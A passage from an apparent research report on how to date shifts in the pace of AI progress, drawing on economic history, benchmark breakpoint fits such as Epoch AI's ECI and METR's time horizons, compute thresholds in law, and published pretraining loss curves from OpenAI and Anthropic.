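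Kahn and Rich designed their model after the acceleration, so its success on the 1990s is weaker evidence than it looks. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) runs a similar two-regime model on data that stop in 1997. The estimated probability of high growth was rising by then but still far from certainty. The paper uses today's revised figures, so an analyst in 1997 with the original figures would have been even less sure.

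The next change in the trend tested the New York model in real time. In the third quarter of 2005, the model began to signal a return to slow growth. Statisticians then revised pay upwards, the probability of slow growth fell below 5%, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". By August 2007, statisticians had cut their growth figures for the previous three years, and the same model now dated the start of a slowdown to 2004. Its estimates wavered again after productivity surged in 2009. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) reported that the probability of slow growth rose from about 40% in June 2011 to 90% two months later, after another round of downward revisions.

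The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which updates the same model, counts this episode as a success in which the model detected the slowdown within about two years. This fairly describes the estimates for August 2007. But the comparison uses only the data available each August, so it leaves out November 2006, when the model assigned a very high probability to the wrong conclusion.

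The fast growth that most economists accepted in 2001 therefore lasted only about four more years. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) reasonably concludes from such changes of mind that the trend shifts often, is hard to identify at the time, or both.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, recognized the 1990s rise in productivity growth early. He distrusted the official productivity figures in 1996 because businesses were investing so heavily in computers. According to Daly, he looked at individual industries and found retailers cutting their stocks with inventory software and truckers using GPS to avoid driving empty. The Federal Reserve held off raising interest rates, and revised data later supported his view. This is good evidence that reports from firms can show a change before national statistics do, but it is only one case, and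 people remember it because it came out well. Nobody could have worked out a break date or a growth rate from a list of examples.

Late recognition of a change can also alter the markers that analysts would use to date it. Edge and colleagues built a model economy in which productivity growth rises permanently. If everyone recognizes this at once, long-term interest rates go up, and investment and employment fall sharply. If people learn of it gradually, investment and employment boom for years, which is closer to what happened in the late 1990s. An analyst looking for the transition in employment data would need to know what people believed at the time to tell whether to expect a rise or a fall.

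### Electricity

How long electricity took to raise productivity depends on the starting date. Daly counts nearly a hundred years, from Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry's work on electric current in the 1830s to the productivity gains of the 1920s. Counting from Thomas Edison's commercial lighting in 1879 gives about forty years.

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and building. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. But few owners would tear down a sound factory to do so. In 1900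 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they passed half only around 1920.

Even the productivity surge of the 1920s is an imperfect marker of when electricity began to matter. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the surge and compare American electrification with its different course in Britain. If other causes contributed, the timing of the surge depended partly on them.

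Computers followed a similar path. The Cleveland Fed economists note that the information technology revolution, which most people date from the 1970s, coincided with more than twenty years of slow productivity growth.

Both stories are reasons not to use productivity to date a capability, but they are a poor guide to how long AI will take. Daly sets the timelines of electricity and AI side by side, with AI's foundations in the 1930s to 1950s. AI is now about where electricity was shortly before its productivity surge if we count from those foundations, but about where electricity was in the early 1880s, decades before the surge, if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

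### The Industrial Revolution

Economists are still revising their estimates of when the Industrial Revolution happened and how abrupt it was. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated British national income and found a marked acceleration in the late eighteenth century. From the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that such estimates gave too much weight to cotton, which was growing extraordinarily fast but was at first a small part of the economy. Their corrected figures show slower growth and a much more gradual acceleration. The dates of the spinning machines and steam engines have not changed, but the machines took longer to affect national income than the earlier estimates suggested.

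In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson revised the dating of English economic growth again by estimating productivity from wages and population back to 1250. Wages alone would mislead, since they rose after the Black Death only because workers had become scarce. After allowing for this, they found no productivity growth before about 1600, slow growth for the next two centuries, and faster growth from about 1810. The transition therefore dates to around 1600 if the threshold is any lasting growth, or to about 1810 if it is the faster pace of the industrial age.

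Economists changed the dates without any new data from the eighteenth century, by weighting old records differently and separating causes that earlier work had combined. An AI transition could be redated in the same way long after the official statistics were last revised.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Analysts recognised the largest changes soonest, as the formulas for break dates would suggest. The NBER committee needed four months to date the collapse of 2020, while some of the world's best-informed economists needed several years to recognise a rise of about 1.5 points in productivity growth. The first date given for a productivity shift was also usually revised. The Cleveland Fed economists observe that the model's estimated dates for the shifts of both the 1990s and the 2000s moved earlier as new and revised data arrived.

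A large effect from AI might therefore be easier to date than the productivity shifts were, but models fitted to those shifts could misclassify it. A model with two regimes, at about 1.3% and 3% growth, can only assign new data to one or the other. If AI pushed growth to 6%, the model would classify it as a return to the 3% regime of the 1950s.

The comparison is weakest on speed. Recessions and productivity regimes last for months or years, so a date announced a year late still describes something recent. AI systems change faster. The NBER committee took fifteen months to date each of the last two troughs. At METR's doubling time of seven months, the length of task that AI systems can complete more than quadruples in that time. Developers might replace the systems involved several times before a similar committee agreed on an AI transition.

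The economists also had public data. Federal agencies and other organisations publish the series that the NBER committee uses, so anyone can check its reasoning. For AI, developers hold much of the best evidence, including training records, internal test results and the date on which staff began to use a model. They can see this evidence much sooner than a statistical agency sees GDP, so private data could shorten the recognition lag for the developer while lengthening it for everybody else. Private data also make it harder to reconstruct the past. Edge and colleagues could recover what forecasters knew in January 1997 because the government had printed the figures in an annual report. To find out what a developer's tests showed in a given month, outsiders would need the developer to have kept the old results and to be willing to share them.

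## When do benchmark scores say progress changed pace?

Benchmark scores suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024, but estimates of the month range from February to October. These scores are the closest thing AI has to the public data series that economists use. They often appear within weeks of a model's release and go back several years. Epoch AI and METR publish the data behind theirs, so anyone can repeat the fits. There are gaps, however, because METR's limited capacity can delay or prevent measurements, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

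### How a model gets its place on the scale

The ECI relies on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that works much like the ECI:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

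Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. A model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time, and a model four units better succeeds 98% of the time. A computer searches for the values of θ, b and a that best fit all the results at once. The ECI applies the same curve to scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

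All the scores are estimated together, so new results can change old scores. Between Epoch AI's December 2025 and September 2026 data, the scores of most record-setting models changed by less than a point. Weaker models' scores changed more. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points and Llama 3-70B gained 3.4.

METR's time horizon uses a similar curve but replaces the estimated difficulty with the time that people need. For each model, METR fits

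ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. The 50% time horizon is the t that makes the right-hand side zero, which is 2^(α/β). With α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, for example, it is 64 minutes. The same model's 80% time horizon is only 13 minutes.

The human times are estimates too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that METR typically had about four people attempt each of its 228 tasks and averaged the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the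 time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every seven months, that could move the date on which AI crossed an eight-hour threshold by more than eight months, even if the estimated pace were right. The pace could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers took on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. This matters for 2024, when the best models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's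 o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024.

But the straight-line assumption probably does not account for the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published time horizons. The published series is therefore a fairly good record of how fast ability grew, even though the assumption makes it a poor guide to what a 15-minute time horizon means.

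### A break in April, or in October

In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new ECI record since December 2021. The best fit placed the bend at 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Progress ran at 8.3 ECI points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it. The two-segment fit had a better BIC than a single line by 3.4 points, and it also had the better BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets.

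An error in a release date can move the bend too. One of the 17 records was a score of 132.3 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI dated to 24 May 2024. In Epoch AI's later data, a version released that September scores about the same, and the May version scores only 127.2. Correcting this one entry and repeating the search moves the bend by about a month, to early May.

Epoch AI also applied its method to METR's time horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. An independent analyst fitted two line segments to METR's series and dated the bend to February or March 2024, about seven months earlier. When the analyst repeatedly dropped a fifth of the models at random, half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and one in twenty fell before 2023. Hardly any could have been as late as October. The two analyses may have produced different dates because they included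 different models.

### Four measures and eight curves

Progress can also speed up gradually, but Epoch AI did not compare its bent line with a smooth curve until its April 2026 study. That study used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

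Epoch AI fitted eight shapes to each measure:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning models and all others
- a straight line with one bend if the BIC justified it
- five curves that steepen smoothly: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date

Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Developers train these models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results such as correct answers or working code.

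Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict poorly. It fitted each curve to early data only (for the ECI, scores up to June 2024) and measured the error in the curve's predictions for the next six months. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curve and measuring the error again, until it reached the end of the series. Epoch AI also ran one version of the analysis with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another that filled in values for the days between releases, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in every version.

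Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the separate lines gave the best forecasts overall, showing a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then progress two to three times as fast as for other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at working under such tight limits. But WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace.

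The study provides better evidence that progress sped up than of when it did, because several of the smooth curves forecast nearly as well as the separate lines, and a smooth curve has no breakpoint that could be dated. The finding may also not apply to AI progress in general, since the three measures that accelerated are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

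### Moving the date to September

In a new analysis using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten non-reasoning models that had set records and another to the thirteen reasoning models that had. The non-reasoning line rose 6 points a year and the reasoning line rose 14. This time Epoch AI sorted the models beforehand instead of searching for a break date, so September 2024 is simply when the first reasoning models came out.

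| Data | Date of the break | Change of pace | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 to 15.5 points a year | Best-fitting bend |
| METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's fit | October 2024 | 40% faster | Best-fitting bend |
| METR's time horizons, independent fit | February or March 2024 | Faster | Best-fitting bend |
| ECI, September 2026 | September 2024 | 6 to 14 points a year | Release of the first reasoning models |

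The April and September dates may refer to the same event. In the later analysis, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards, so a fit that forced them to meet would show the jump as a change in slope well before the first reasoning model.

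The individual scores complicate that explanation, because the non-reasoning models sped up too. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus set a record of only 126.5 in February 2024. A year later GPT-4.5, also a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year of about 11 points, and the faster stretch began before o1. Epoch AI acknowledges that the division between the two kinds of model isn't clear-cut. Over the same few months, developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

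The flat year after GPT-4 could also mean that progress paused and then resumed. If the two trend lines don't have to meet, they fit the 17 scores from December 2025 best when split between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Scores then rise about 15 points a year before the split and 16 after it, with roughly a year of progress lost in between. But only five scores come before the split, and four of those are from before 2023, a period for which Epoch AI advises caution. METR's longer series gives this reading some support, because the pace increased but did not double. Time horizons doubled about every six months from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4, and every four to five and a half months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to late 2025, depending on which of two November 2025 models ends the series.

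### Which company is in front

The highest ECI score at any time belongs to the leading company, so a break in the trend of top scores need not mean that the whole industry sped up. In a late-2026 comment on the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. This put OpenAI in the lead and made its trend nearly the same as the frontier's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled.

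Epoch AI's list of scores largely supports this. Of the thirteen records since September 2024, OpenAI set ten, Google two and Anthropic one. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But the later rate depends heavily on Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. If the series stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the later rate is 16 points a year.

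If nostalgebraist is right, using the frontier to date a company's break can give the wrong date or miss the break, because a company that is behind can double its pace without moving the frontier until it catches up. The decomposition also bears on the cause of Anthropic's break, which nostalgebraist thinks could be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead concludes from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is speeding up its own development.

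This argument also applies to the 2024 date. If each company changed its training at a different time, the industry had several breaks, and the search for a single break found the leading company's.

### When the test runs out

Benchmarks saturate because scores follow a logistic curve. A model whose ability is four units above a test's difficulty scores 98%, and one five units above scores 99%, so a large gain in ability barely changes the score. Once models reach that range, the benchmark can show only that their ability is above some level. If the threshold is higher than that level, an analyst can tell that models crossed it after a certain date, but not how long after.

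METR's tasks were approaching that point by early 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein stressing to readers of the chart that the measurement is "extremely noisy." The interval spans 3.6 doublings, so on that measurement alone, the date of a 12-hour threshold would be uncertain by about two years if time horizons double every seven months, and by well over a year if they double every four.

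When a benchmark has few tasks at the relevant length, a handful of results can change the trend. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes raised a model's time horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were computer-security challenges and machine-learning engineering, which developers were already training their models to do. A company could therefore raise its models' time horizons without trying to, by improving the products it wanted to sell.

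Harder tasks can extend the series, but analysts then have to link them to the old ones by running some of the same models on both sets. If the link is wrong, every later model's score will be too high or too low, and the series will appear to break at the point where the tests changed. METR's existing tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that human time may not predict difficulty in the same way beyond that. If 100-hour tasks turn out to be only slightly harder for AI than 30-hour ones, time horizons will rise sharply even if ability keeps improving at the same pace. A statistical model that assumes a straight line would not reveal the problem.

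METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks leave more room for improvement, but the scores depend on human graders, and the results could date a change of pace only if the graders' standards stayed the same for years.

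For the newest models, METR has also relied on evidence that is harder to place on a long-run scale. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's performance on a single task, speeding up the training of a small language model. This evidence may be enough to rank two neighbouring models, but it is much less useful for comparing progress in 2026 with progress in 2024.

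### Do benchmark dates run ahead of useful ability?

Benchmarks mostly contain tidy tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading, so a model may pass them well before it is very useful at work. METR has found, for example, that a project's maintainers would refuse to merge some code that passes a benchmark's tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

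Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the time horizons implied by models' ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how long a task their models can complete inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If Naam's comparison is fair, AI would reach a given task length in real work almost three years later than the benchmark scores imply if time horizons double every seven months, or twenty months later if they double every four.

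The gap may be smaller than it appears. Naam's benchmark figures are time horizons converted from ECI scores rather than measured by METR, and for the strongest models the conversion extrapolates beyond the tasks METR has tested. The companies' tasks may also have become harder as the models improved, since staff who trust a model tend to give it more difficult work. That would hold the internal figures down even if the models were improving quickly.

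A constant gap would also matter much less for a break date than for a level threshold. If real work always lagged the benchmark by the same factor, useful ability would reach each level later, but its growth would speed up at the same time as the benchmark's. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is too short to show that the trends differ, but if the gap is widening, benchmarks overstate the recent pace as well as the level.

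The relationship between tests and work also varies by field. Nguyen and Fithian cite research by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at it, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR had also found a weak relationship for questions about videos. A break in software time horizons is therefore a poor guide to when AI progress sped up in fields such as accounting or law. The new workplace measures cannot settle whether useful ability began to grow faster in 2024, because Hong tested only recent models and Naam's growth comparison starts in June 2026.

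## What can compute and training records show?

Benchmarks test finished models, but developers create records while they prepare and train a model, some of them years before anyone can test it. They need land and electricity for a data centre, then chips, then months of computation, during which they track how well the model predicts text. These records can be an early sign of a stronger model and can help explain a break in benchmark scores, but developers keep the most informative ones private.

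### What leaves a record

Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. They can estimate a model's total from its size and the amount of training data, because training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a fragment of text). OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Analysts can also estimate the total by multiplying the hours of chip time by the chips' top speed and by the share of that speed reached in practice.

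Both methods need figures that developers often withhold. For gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, OpenAI gave the amount of training text only as "trillions" of tokens, which is too vague for the first method. It did report that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so if the run reached 20% to 40% of that speed, it used between 1.5 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies usually publish neither figure for their leading models.

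Epoch AI keeps a public database of training compute. It expects its estimates to be right within a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models whose developers have not disclosed the details. It puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of five either way gives a range from 4 × 10^24 to 10^26. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a fivefold error in either direction shifts the estimated date of crossing a compute threshold by about a year.

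| Record | Who holds it | When outsiders see it | How far outside estimates can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | The developer | At release, later, or never | By a factor of two, or five for recent undisclosed models |
| Chip purchases | Chipmakers and buyers | Company sales totals every quarter, individual orders seldom | Totals change little, but each buyer's share is often a guess |
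| Power connections | Utilities, grid operators and site owners | Often years before the power arrives | Planned capacity and start dates often change |
| Data-centre construction | Owners, builders and local authorities | In permits, then in satellite images | The buildings are visible, but analysts have to infer what chips are inside |
| Pretraining loss | The developer | Whenever the developer chooses | Outsiders can measure it only for models they can download |

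Data centre construction and power connections are leading indicators of compute, and compute is a leading indicator of capability, but the lead time varies. A finished data centre makes a larger training run possible, but it does not determine when the run will happen or how well it will go. Companies also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers, so a company's chip purchases give only an upper limit on the compute it used for any one model.

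### Legal thresholds date an input

Some laws use compute as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold or learning that it will. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

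A developer can date such a crossing to the day. A run that performs 10^24 FLOP a day crosses the European threshold after ten days and the Californian one after a hundred. But the model is still in training on both days, and nobody knows yet what it will be able to do.

The capability that a given amount of compute produces also changes from year to year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 FLOP three to four years later.

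That figure comes from runs a million times smaller than the European threshold, and it may not hold for large ones. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help little at small scale but a great deal at large scale. Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, is a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. When a company scales up such a design and gets a much better model, the improvement can't be cleanly divided between the design and the compute.

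A model can also gain capabilities without crossing California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says this total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. He guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fell below the threshold. If so, Opus 4.6 was below it when it found over a hundred real bugs in Firefox.

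### The break in OpenAI's loss

Pretraining loss is a closer measure of capability than compute, because it measures what the computation achieved. Until late 2026 the leading companies rarely shared it. On 22 November OpenAI published the losses for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of the company, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

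OpenAI measured every model on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

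Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight segments to the losses of the released models. The best-fitting break date was February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The public learned of the break nine months after its estimated date, whereas OpenAI could have followed it model by model.

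The fitted line before the break averages over uneven progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. So if the threshold is GPT-5.5's level of loss, OpenAI crossed it around the start of 2025. The break falls a year later because it describes the overall trend across OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.5 was an outlier.

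### Why the loss fell faster

The explanation with the largest consequences is that AI had begun to speed up pretraining research, but it fits poorly with the timing. A base model released in February 2026 had finished pretraining some time earlier and used still older ideas, so much of the speedup would have to have come from the AI tools of 2025. dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up through pretraining than through later stages of training. OpenAI's post also places a possible "avalanche" of pretraining advances in 2027, which suggests that the company did not think one had already happened. This doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from AI, particularly to the models released later in 2026.

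More compute could also explain the break. Loss falls as a power law in compute, which is a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts loss by about the same proportion. If compute grows by a steady percentage, the absolute fall in loss should shrink slightly each year. For compute alone to make loss fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of compute would have to rise about seven times as fast. A company whose training runs had been growing fourfold a year would have to start growing them about 16,000-fold a year, which is impossible. Compute can explain the break only if OpenAI's pretraining runs had barely been growing beforehand.

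gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this is what happened. On this account, OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would then have had a backlog of human research to apply and a stock of chips larger than its earlier runs had been able to use. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for one or more bigger runs. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

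The published losses fit gw's account reasonably well. Loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 by about autumn 2026, or a little over 0.04 a year. That is roughly twice the pace before the break and less than a third of the pace after it. A company that stalled and then caught up would produce this pattern, and its loss should fall more slowly once it has caught up. If AI-driven research caused the break, the fast pace should continue or increase. The data so far cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a one-off drop near the end of a series looks much like a steeper slope. Data from a few more base models would probably help more than another analysis of the existing 13.

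In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining still yields gains. The chart is good evidence of that for 2026 under either explanation.

The shape of the curve could also come partly from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out text is small. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI replaced between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a higher loss per token, about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference would cancel more than two years of progress at the old pace. If OpenAI did not correct for such a change, the curve from 2023 to 2025 looks flatter than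 it should. The switch would not explain a steep fall in 2026, though, unless the tokenizer changed again.

Recent models also train on more code, so a test made of code might overstate their ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov checked this on downloadable models by measuring their loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all more recent than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, and choosing one over another made little difference to the main result. That makes the worry less serious, though Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models or OpenAI's code.

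### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR then added to its post that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different texts, so analysts can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

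This comparison favours gw's account of OpenAI. If new AI tools had caused the whole break, a similar break should appear at Anthropic, which also had such tools. A stall at OpenAI would produce a sharp break only there. But the weaker acceleration at Anthropic, if it is real, needs another cause. More compute may not be enough to explain it, since many of that year's Claude models stayed under 10^26 FLOP. METR had also written in its study of Anthropic's research that it was confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration in capability. dprkay was unsure whether this also ruled out a one-off jump in compute.

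Even a perfectly measured break in loss would not mean an equal break in ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki acknowledges. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error, while the larger fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could manipulate the measure, which would matter more if governments or companies adopted limits based on it.

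### Why capability indices show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's similar index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), sped up in early 2026 when OpenAI's loss did. In 2024, most of Epoch AI's capability measures accelerated while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat.

Reinforcement learning explains most of the 2024 discrepancy. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes how OpenAI makes its reasoning models by training existing base models further. The published loss is for the base model before that training. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to plan, check its work and try another approach without changing the loss on OpenAI's chart. According to OpenAI, writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower the loss either.

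GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of a capability gain that a record of pretraining loss would barely show. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. The models were released eleven months apart, yet the 22-point gap is more than a year of progress even at the faster pace that followed the 2024 break. Kaplan argues more generally that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on indices such as the ECI but left loss nearly unchanged.

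Ivanov estimated how much AI progress came from something other than lower loss. Using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) did not come from lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

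Loss alone is therefore a poor way to date a capability transition, but it can help identify the cause. For example, if nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's break of late 2025, capability should have started improving faster then without loss falling faster. The hint of faster-falling loss at Anthropic comes from 2026, which is too late to count against this explanation of the original break. Something else may have added to the break afterwards.

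The discrepancy of 2026 is harder to explain, because lower loss should help a model on most tests. In a METR research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Both indices let models write at length. OpenAI's scores could therefore have risen in 2024 and 2025 because its models got better at using that text, even though its base models did not improve. If so, more of the progress in 2026 would have come from the base models, and the indices would have kept rising at about the same pace.

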